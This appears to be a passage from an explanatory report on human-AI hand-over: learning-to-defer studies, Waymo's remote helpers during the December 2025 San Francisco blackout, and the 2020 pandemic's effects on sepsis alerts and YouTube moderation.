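In a simulation with three groups of cases, the model did well on two and no better than chance on the third. The simulated experts were right 1%, 80% or 95% of the time. A rule fitted to the average expert handed the same cases to every expert. The new rule handed nothing to the worst expert and the whole difficult group to the best one. The team also tested the new rule on everyday pictures, traffic signs and skin lesions, using ten simulated experts in training and replacing five of them for the test. The more the experts' skills differed, the larger the new rule's advantage was.

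If the sample is missing, the model keeps nearly 99% of cases instead of handing them to the person. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe because the model has no information about the person, but it is safe only if the model's confidence is still reliable. If an unknown locum and an unfamiliar kind of patient arrived on the same day, the model would keep almost every case, even though its confidence may be unreliable for those patients.

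Real people have proved harder to model than simulated ones. Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, trained a system on answers from many people and then adjusted it to one individual. This improved its predictions of simulated experts, especially those who were good at only a few kinds of picture. It did not consistently help with recorded answers from 11 real people. The adjustment used 100 of the 200 pictures each person had labelled. People in that dataset are right about 95% of the time on average, so 100 pictures contain only about five mistakes from which to learn someone's weaknesses.

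A later method, described by Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, needs even fewer examples. It starts from as few as 20 answers per expert, and software generates the rest of the training answers. They report that the resulting system quickly approaches the performance of one trained on every expert's true answers. But on the ten-category pictures, their simulated experts were always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two. Twenty answers can reveal a pattern that regular, but a real radiologist's errors are rarer and less regular.

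### When the person tires

Mou and colleagues deal with a person whose reliability changes during a session. In their version of the ideal rule, the person's chance of being right depends on the time t as well as on the case. The model's chance of being right does not vary with time, because they assume that the task does not change. Tracking changes in the person's accuracy helps only if it crosses the model's. If an analyst's accuracy falls from 99% to 95% on cases where the model's is 90%, the right decision is still to hand every such case to the analyst.

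One of the two versions learns a separate hand-over score for each position in the session, such as the thirtieth picture. The other is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from case to case. Its input also includes whether the person's last checked answer was right. It gets this feedback only on cases it handed over, since the person never answers the others.

In the main test, each session had 50 pictures, and simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled pictures online. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another had a brief lapse and recovered. The third improved, stayed near perfect and then declined.

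| | Early accuracy, then sharp decline | Brief lapse | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hand-over rule | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

When the team replayed the three people's actual answers, the recurrent network beat the ordinary rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

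Feedback added little, as the bottom two rows show. Most of the gain came from learning in advance when each person would decline, and the test used the same curve. The method works better when performance follows a predictable daily rhythm than when it changes unexpectedly. When the team added an unexpected drop of 15 points for five pictures, the recurrent network's advantage during the drop shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for one person, from 2.2 to 0.7 for another and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third. Feedback became more useful in these periods but never added more than about 0.6 points. In sessions that ran ten pictures longer than those in training, the network did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary rule in the worst case.

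It is also unclear how often fatigue is large enough to matter. Only 18 of the 2,571 people in the picture dataset lost more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session, and the three people in the test came from those 18. For a chest X-ray test, the team simulated a radiologist's working week based on a study of 117,402 hospital reports. At a realistic scale, the changes were too small to alter any hand-over decisions, so the researchers multiplied the swings within each day by three or six. The new methods then did clearly better than the ordinary rule. Mou and colleagues call this a stress test, and it does not show that real radiologists' fatigue would justify the extra software.

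The assumption that the task stays the same matters more when a pair's environment shifts. If a new kind of case is hard for both the model and the person, the person starts to make mistakes. The feedback then makes the person look tired, so the system gives more cases to a model that is also failing. Mou and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that letting the model take over reduces human oversight if the model errs. They want people to remain able to override it. A system that rarely hands over cases also can't detect when the person has recovered, so they suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

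### Hand-over with a limited workload

One way to restrict human work is to put a price on it. If each human decision costs C, the ideal rule becomes:

hand over x if P(m = y | x) − C ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all answers k

With C = 0.1, the person must be at least 10 points more likely to be right than the model. Gao and colleagues varied this price on the biomedical sentences, using the recorded answers and no shift:

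| Price of a human decision | People alone | Model alone | Hand-over system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 |

When human work was free, the system did no better than the people alone. At a price of 0.1, it beat both the people and the model by dividing the cases between them. At high prices, it left the work to the model. Another version of the system could choose among the five workers. With free human work, it scored 270.4 and sent nothing to the weakest worker, who was right 64% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest charging more for the best worker's time, so the system saves that person for cases where others would do much worse.

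A penalty for each handoff does not cap the number of handoffs, however. In the worked example, each case that the detector moves from the model to a person raises the chance of a right answer by about 27 percentage points. If the estimates were accurate, a 10-point penalty that kept the workload manageable in familiar conditions would not prevent any of the 500 extra handoffs. Raising the penalty would reduce the load, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose a new figure while the queue grew.

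When people can review only a fixed number of cases, the system has to compare cases with one another. If analysts can take 200 cases a day, the system could rank the day's cases by how much a person is expected to improve on the model, and hand over the top 200. This ranking is simple when the work can wait until evening. A payment or a moving car needs an immediate answer, so the system has to decide whether to use one of the remaining human reviews before it knows what else will arrive. A change in environment also distorts the ranking, because a falsely confident model ranks its worst cases near the bottom.

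In 2022, Leitão and colleagues called for human capacity to be managed explicitly, but they tested no method. Mou and colleagues describe newer work by Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different Zhang) that accounts for both limited capacity and fatigue. The method treats a person's accuracy as a function of the work they have already done, and learns when to hand over cases within a set budget. Capacity and fatigue interact because extra cases tire the person, which lowers the value of handing over the next one.

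### Simulated experts and real people

The experiments differ in how much they can say about real people:

| What the method handles | Tested by | Simulated people | Recorded answers from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gao and colleagues | Yes | Five crowd workers |
| A price on human work | Gao and colleagues | Yes | The same five crowd workers |
| Adjusting to one person | Raman and Yee | Yes | 11 picture labellers |
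| A new person from a known group | Tailor and colleagues | Yes | No |
| A new person, with very few examples | Ramgolam and colleagues | Yes | No |
| A person whose reliability changes | Mou and colleagues | Yes | Three picture labellers |

All of these tests used answers recorded from people who had worked through an ordinary mixture of easy and hard cases, without a working hand-over system. When a model hands over the cases it can't do, the person gets them one after another and may tire sooner or lose the sense of what a normal case looks like. A person who knows that the software has already answered the easy cases may also judge the rest differently, for instance by expecting fraud in every purchase. Replaying recorded answers can't capture either effect because people gave the answers before the system existed. Measuring these effects requires observing people who use a running system,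 as in the clinics that have tried hand-over in cancer screening.

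## Robotaxis and their remote helpers in the San Francisco blackout

Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis driven by software, which can send a question to a person in a distant office when it meets something ambiguous. This form of deferral works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to so many questions at once that the people answering them fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply.

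### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The times below come from three sources: Smart Cities Dive (2025); the account that Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services; and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

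| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's outage becomes significant. It peaks two hours later at about 130,000 customers. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
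| About 5 p.m. | Requests for help rise far above their usual volume, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then blocks. |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline about the blocked ambulance. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

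The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

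According to Waymo, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

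The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also concedes that the harm from stopped cars is hard to separate from the harm from the outage.

### What the remote helpers control

Waymo calls its helpers remote assistance agents. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about such staff. According to Waymo's letter in reply, the helpers work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to a free helper with the right training, who answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the helper then returns to the pool.

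The software keeps control of steering and braking throughout and can reject a suggestion. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained helper move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its helpers more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

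About 70 Waymo helpers are on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 for each helper on duty. The software resolves most requests for help before a person replies. Markey's office found that none of the seven companies would disclose how often helpers step in, so outsiders cannot work out how close these teams are to their limit on an ordinary day.

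Here a person advises and a machine decides, the reverse of the advice pairing. But once Waymo's software has requested confirmation at a dark signal, it waits there, so a helper who cannot steer the car can still delay it by being busy with another car.

### Why the requests came together

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But at some of them, the software asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in these requests.

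A shared pool of helpers is efficient as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose a fleet averages 60 requests a minute, and each car's requests are independent of every other car's. The number in a given minute then typically varies by about 8, the square root of 60. A minute with 90 requests would be rare, and one with 140 would practically never happen. A company that staffed for 140 would seem to have plenty to spare.

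The calculation fails when one event causes all the requests. A single fire led hundreds of cars to request help with the same question, so requests that were normally spread over the day arrived together. This has the form of a common-cause failure, although nothing in the cars had broken. The same event also weakened the backups. Waymo's facilities lost power, and its emergency phone line was overloaded. The city's 911 operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more, so the people who might have pushed a stopped car aside were unusually busy.

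Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support his view, since software that could not handle a dark signal would have run into problems by early afternoon. Waymo says it set its confirmation rules during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The rules were harmless with a small fleet but became a problem with 829 cars on the streets.

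### A queue with 70 helpers

A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. The numbers are invented, except for the 70 helpers. Suppose 800 cars are in a blackout, each meets a dark signal after every two minutes of driving, and a helper takes 30 seconds to answer a request. The 70 helpers can then answer 140 requests a minute. Let p be the share of dark signals at which a car sends a request.

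A moving car sends a request every 2/p minutes on average. While the helpers keep up, each request stops a car for half a minute, so:

cars standing = 800 × 0.5 / (2/p + 0.5)

Once the helpers are all busy, they release 140 cars a minute. The backlog stops growing when the moving cars also send 140 requests a minute, which takes 280/p moving cars. The rest stand:

cars standing = 800 − 280/p

| Dark signals that prompt a request | Cars standing | Average length of a stop |
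|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 30% | 56 | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 240 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 100% | 520 | 3 minutes 43 seconds |

Going from 10% to 30% adds only 36 standing cars, while going from 30% to 50% adds 184. At 30%, four-fifths of the helpers are busy but a manager sees no delays, which matches Woods's description of a system close to saturation.

At 50%, 800 moving cars would send 200 requests a minute, 60 more than the helpers can answer. The backlog would grow until enough cars were standing in traffic to bring demand down to a level the helpers can manage. A waiting car meets no further signals, so it sends no new requests.

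The example favors the company in two ways. It assigns all 70 helpers to San Francisco, though they serve every city. If the other cities keep 20 of them busy, 400 cars are stopped at the 50% setting, for four minutes each. The example also ignores traffic. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a boxed-in car's request doesn't free it until the car in front moves, so taking requests in a poor order can lengthen the delays beyond what the shortage of staff would cause.

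### What a car does while it waits

The delays mattered because cars waited at intersections. Smith argues that software that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as "level 4", the industry's term for a car that can reach a safe state without human help. According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection drives on until it finds a place to pull over. But on 20 December the helpers were still replying, only late, and the cars at the intersections were waiting for those replies.

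Other companies describe defaults that also cover late answers. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the driverless-truck company Aurora says that if a helper does not respond "for whatever reason", the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, writes in its own reply that it tracks how busy its helpers are and, if needed, brings in more of them or reduces the number of robotaxis available, which limits demand for help before a queue forms. Both are the companies' own accounts of their designs, and neither reports how the design performed in a citywide emergency.

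No default is safe everywhere. Pulling over requires a free stretch of kerb, which is hard to reach from a jammed intersection. Driving on after a time limit keeps traffic moving but removes the human check in cases where the software requested one. In the queue example at 50%, if each car waited at most 30 seconds for a helper and then proceeded as at a four-way stop, about 150 cars would be stopped instead of 240, and about one request in seven would go unanswered. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often a helper would have answered "don't go", a figure Waymo has not published.

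### Waymo's changes and what they give up

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that receive this information cross dark signals what Waymo calls "more decisively". If this lowered the share of signals that prompt a request from 50% to 10%, the number of standing cars in the example would fall from 240 to 20 with no new staff. But fewer requests also mean fewer of the human checks that Waymo had added out of caution. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the 7,000 crossings were without incident, but helpers had confirmed some of them, so we can't tell from the record how well the cars do without those checks. The marking also applies to every car in the region, so a mistake would affect them all at once.

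Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act sooner. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives attributed the delay to PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return and to a company protocol of getting riders to their destinations before stopping. Acting on an early alert means stranding or refusing some riders on days when the problem would have passed. Even a prompt suspension doesn't clear the streets at once, because the cars still have to cross dark intersections on their way to a depot, and reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

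Waymo says it has improved its ability to add staff in an emergency, but it gave no numbers at the hearing. In the queue example, 89 helpers could keep up if half of the dark signals prompted a request, and it would take 160 if all of them did. Most of the extra people would have little to do on an ordinary day. Staff borrowed from other work would cost less but have less practice. Waymo also certifies helpers separately for each type of request, so it would need to train its reserves in advance.

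Better software can make this problem worse. Waymo writes that requests per mile have fallen over time and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose ordinary requests fall by half and the company cuts the team from 70 to 35, but cars still request help at half of all intersections in a new kind of emergency. Then 520 of the 800 cars are stopped, each for more than seven minutes. A company that sizes its team by normal demand therefore loses surge capacity as its software improves, unless the software also gets better at handling the emergency.

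SFCTA reports one more change, a triage system that ranks operational problems by urgency. It could free a blocked ambulance sooner but make everyone else wait longer. The fire department and the emergency managers wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" messages directly to its software. Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

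Faster answers from remote helpers are useful only if they are right. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software asked a helper whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this as a preliminary finding, and the federal investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

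The car was right to stop, and the remote helper made the outcome worse. Markey's office sees the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is more plausible when the car can check the advice itself. If a helper suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can refuse. But when the software asks about a fact it is unsure of, it has little to check the answer against.

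San Francisco supervisors and Markey objected to Waymo's use of helpers in the Philippines. The helper who made the mistake in Austin was in Novi, Michigan, so working overseas does not explain it. Waymo measures helpers on handling time as well as correctness, and a long queue adds pressure to be quick. The investigators have not said whether time pressure contributed to the Austin mistake.

The bus problem also extended beyond one helper. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles over it in December 2025, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another case on 25 March. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and that the company refused. He asks what criteria should decide when a company takes its vehicles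 off the road.

### The critics, Waymo's reply and California's rules

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations in an article carried by Cyprus Mail. The rules would include a requirement for backup teams in catastrophic failures. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, since they mishandled a blackout. Both would require additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. The city asks that companies expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and rehearse them with local agencies.

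An earthquake would be a harder test than the blackout. It could block roads and cut the mobile network as well as the power, leaving cars with no connection to their remote helpers and few places to pull over. The city's filing mentions gas fires and evacuation routes, where a stopped car could do far more harm than the stopped cars did in December.

Waymo's replies have varied with the audience. At the hearing, its program manager for incident response took "full responsibility" for the communication failures, while a colleague said the helpers' location had made no difference. In its filing with the state, the company called the outage a "novel challenge" and said it raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. Waymo also points to its safety record, which it puts at 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. If accurate,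 that figure is a strong argument for the cars on ordinary days, but it is an average over all those miles and doesn't include delays to ambulances.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state conference on 9 January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but the city still lacks the location and length of each stop, which it wants for disaster planning. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked the federal road safety agency at the end of March to investigate the industry's remote helpers, after his office found no federal standards for them.

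California's rules tightened on 1 July 2026 under a law passed in 2024. Companies must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services, and KQED reports that callers must be able to reach a person within 30 seconds. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, every driverless car also needs a two-way voice device so that a firefighter beside it can talk to a remote operator. These rules address the calls on hold, but the traffic stopped because of the queue of requests from the cars, which the rules would not by themselves shorten.

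In August, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision in the commission's wider review of robotaxi rules, followed on 4 September. By then Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Information about power cuts won't reduce the cars' requests for help in other kinds of emergency. In those situations, the cars will still depend on how many helpers are free and on what the software does until one answers.

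## Hospital alerts and video moderation in the 2020 pandemic

The San Francisco blackout produced more requests than Waymo's helpers could answer. In spring 2020, the first wave of COVID-19 had upset the same balance between workload and available staff in two older human-AI pairings. In American hospitals, sepsis-detection software raised many more alerts for already busy nurses to handle. At YouTube, software kept flagging videos after the company had sent home many of the people who review them. The University of Michigan's hospital responded by switching its software off, while YouTube let its software act without human review. Both cases are now historical, since the sepsis model has a successor and YouTube's reviewers have returned.

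### What a sepsis alert does

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to detect sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, explains that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours. Michigan set its alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

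Such a low threshold produces many false alarms by design. Even if the scores are accurate, a patient who scores exactly 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time. A hospital can accept these false alarms because a missed case may be fatal and a nurse or doctor assesses the patient before treatment starts. This is an advice pairing, and it depends on staff having time to check the alerts.

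The version in use in 2020 was a formula with fixed weights, so it could not adjust when the meaning of its inputs changed. In a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues write that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. In this concept shift, a feverish patient who would earlier probably have had a bacterial infection might now have a virus. The inputs changed too, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

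### Alerts in 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
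|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Cancelled operations explain only part of this change. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, which raises the share to 14% but doesn't change the number of alerts nurses receive. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or whose COVID-19 symptoms resembled sepsis in the model's inputs.

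Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures can't separate those two groups. Some of the extra alerts were probably right. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) found that the virus itself caused sepsis in 28% of hospital stays with a positive COVID-19 test at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. But a correct alert could still prompt the wrong response. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infections, and that those routines may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

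### Who switched the alerts off at Michigan

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses noticed the problem because there were so many alerts that the number "felt untenable", according to Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician quoted by Piatek. Singh headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, which had the authority to switch the model off and did so.

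He also co-wrote the letter and the 24-hospital study. The letter calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to the shift, while the later study says only that a shift could have caused the increase. The study's claim is safer because nobody had checked the alerts against patients' diagnoses.

In the experiment with the early-warning tool, nurses could not reliably tell a misleading prediction from a good one. Nurses at Michigan didn't need to, because they could see that alerts were arriving much faster than usual without judging any single one. They would not have had this warning if the shift had made the model issue fewer alerts. The model had already been missing cases for years. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and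 rarely found one that staff had not already noticed. It took a study of stored records to expose these missed cases, whereas nurses' complaints exposed the excess alerts within a month.

That record also suggests that Michigan lost little by pausing the alerts, though the evidence is mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death in emergency departments that had introduced various kinds of sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no such system had been shown to improve outcomes reliably. Neither they nor Finlayson and colleagues report what happened to sepsis patients during the pause. Michigan later resumed alerts from the same model, before adopting its successor in late 2024.

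### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube also normally had people make the final decision. Its software detected videos that might break the rules, and about 10,000 trained reviewers judged whether they did. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. The software also learns from their decisions.

In March 2020 Google, YouTube's parent company, reduced the number of people in its offices, where some work with the most sensitive content had to be done. YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that this would take down some that broke no rules. The pandemic had taken reviewers away from Facebook and Twitter too, and both issued similar warnings the same day, as Dave (2020) reported in *Social media giants warn of AI content moderation errors*.

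Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* explains why errors were likely. The company had deliberately configured its software to flag videos that *may* violate the rules, and the software was not always as accurate as a human reviewer. That setting is sensible when reviewers check the flagged videos before any are removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 10 million videos in a quarter, that 6 million of them break the rules, and that reviewers judge every one correctly. YouTube then removes 6 million. If the reviewers leave and the software removes everything it flags, YouTube removes 10 million videos, 4 million of them by mistake, even though the software is as accurate as before.

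YouTube says that limiting removals to what its remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It chose instead to "cast a wider net", saying it did so to protect its community. It accepted the most errors in two areas, violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

The figures below come from YouTube's transparency reports, as given by Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, MyJoyOnline and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

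| Quarter | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Reinstated as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 50% |

YouTube later changed how it counted appeals, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. The company said in its blog post that removals more than doubled in the second quarter of 2020, but they rose 87% according to the published totals.

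Creators appealed slightly under 3% of removals in both quarters of 2020, so a manager who watched only the appeal rate would have seen no sign of trouble. The share of appeals that ended in reinstatement was a better signal, because it doubled.

The number of videos YouTube wrongly removed is much harder to estimate. The 161,000 reinstated videos are close to a minimum. If the software's error rate on appealed videos held for all removed videos, the total would be around 5.6 million. That is probably far too high, since people who post spam have little reason to appeal, though some creators with a good case may not have appealed either.

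### How YouTube limited the damage

The company knew that its reviewers were leaving and could decide beforehand what the software should do without them. YouTube announced several limits and safeguards:

- It would not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review, unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules.
- Creators could appeal to a person. Google's *Transparency Report* says that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each appeal.
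- Some videos that nobody had reviewed would stay online but not appear in search results, on the homepage or in recommendations.

Appeals moved human review from before removal to after it. In the second quarter, people had to examine about 325,000 appealed videos instead of millions of flagged ones. This saved reviewers a great deal of time, and YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. But a removed video stayed offline until its creator appealed and someone reviewed it, and if the creator didn't appeal, nobody reviewed it.

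Viewers seem not to have encountered more harmful material. In April 2021 YouTube began publishing an estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* puts the share at about 1.6 million views per billion and reports that it had been steady for six quarters, including the months without most reviewers. This is consistent with YouTube's claim that removing more videos protected people, though nearly twice as many removals did not noticeably lower the share either. The estimate is also YouTube's own, and nobody knows how far the share would have risen under the more cautious option.

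By September 2020 YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. The Financial Times, quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020), called the machines "overzealous censors" and reported that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules. According to Tubefilter (2020), Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the newspaper that people were needed for finer judgements about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. From July to September 2023, YouTube reinstated 26,483 videos, about as many as in late 2019. In most cases today, software again flags a video and a person decides before the company acts.

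### Opposite failures, opposite fallbacks

| | Michigan's sepsis alerts | YouTube's moderation |
|---|---|---|
| What the pandemic changed | The patients, and what a fever meant | The number of reviewers |
| Effect on the pair | More alerts for each nurse | More flagged videos for each reviewer |
| First sign | Nurses' complaints, after about three weeks | Management knew in advance |
| Who decided | The clinical AI committee | Company management |
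| Fallback | People without the software | Software without most of the people |
| Main risk of the fallback | Missed sepsis, not measured | Wrongful removals, partly measured through appeals |

Both the hospitals and YouTube relied on software that over-flagged and people who sorted the flags. Such a pair fails when there are too many flags per available person, whether because flags increase or because fewer people are available. Both cases involved problems with software and staffing. The hospitals' model was inaccurate, but their staff were also stretched. YouTube was short of reviewers, but its software also faced rumours about a disease that hadn't existed when it was trained. YouTube's figures can't be used to separate the wrongful removals caused by unfamiliar videos from those caused by broader flagging or the lack of reviewers.

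YouTube and Michigan could not have used each other's fallbacks. YouTube could not have switched its software off, because 10,000 people can't review everything users upload. Most patients above the Michigan model's threshold did not have sepsis, so the hospital could not have let the model order antibiotics for all of them. An organization can switch an AI off if people can still find the cases themselves, and letting the AI act alone is tolerable if its mistakes are reversible and the people affected can complain. A creator can get a video restored, although a video about current news may be worthless a week later.

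In both cases someone also had the authority to change the pairing quickly. The "stop" button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires helps little if nobody on the ward knows who may press it. Wong and colleagues consider any health system that uses alerts responsible for being able to assess and disable them rapidly. Instead of disabling alerts entirely, a hospital can raise the threshold or silence repeat alerts for the same patient for some hours. This leaves staff with fewer alerts to handle but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

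### Monitoring clinical AI for drift

The 24-hospital figures show what an automatic monitor could have added to the nurses' complaints. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. An alarm set at 12% would have gone off in the third week of the outbreak. An alarm on the raw number of alerts, with the same margin, would have gone off only in the fourth, because the falling number of patients hid the change. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week. On these averages, an alarm on the share of patients would have gained about a week, which is useful but also shows that the nurses' reports worked well. A hospital would still need to investigate after such an alarm, because either a failing model or a ward full of sicker people could set it off.

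Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report concerns and tell them what came of each report. They also recommend that a committee with technical and clinical members watch for changes that no nurse would connect with the software. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to record-keeping software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

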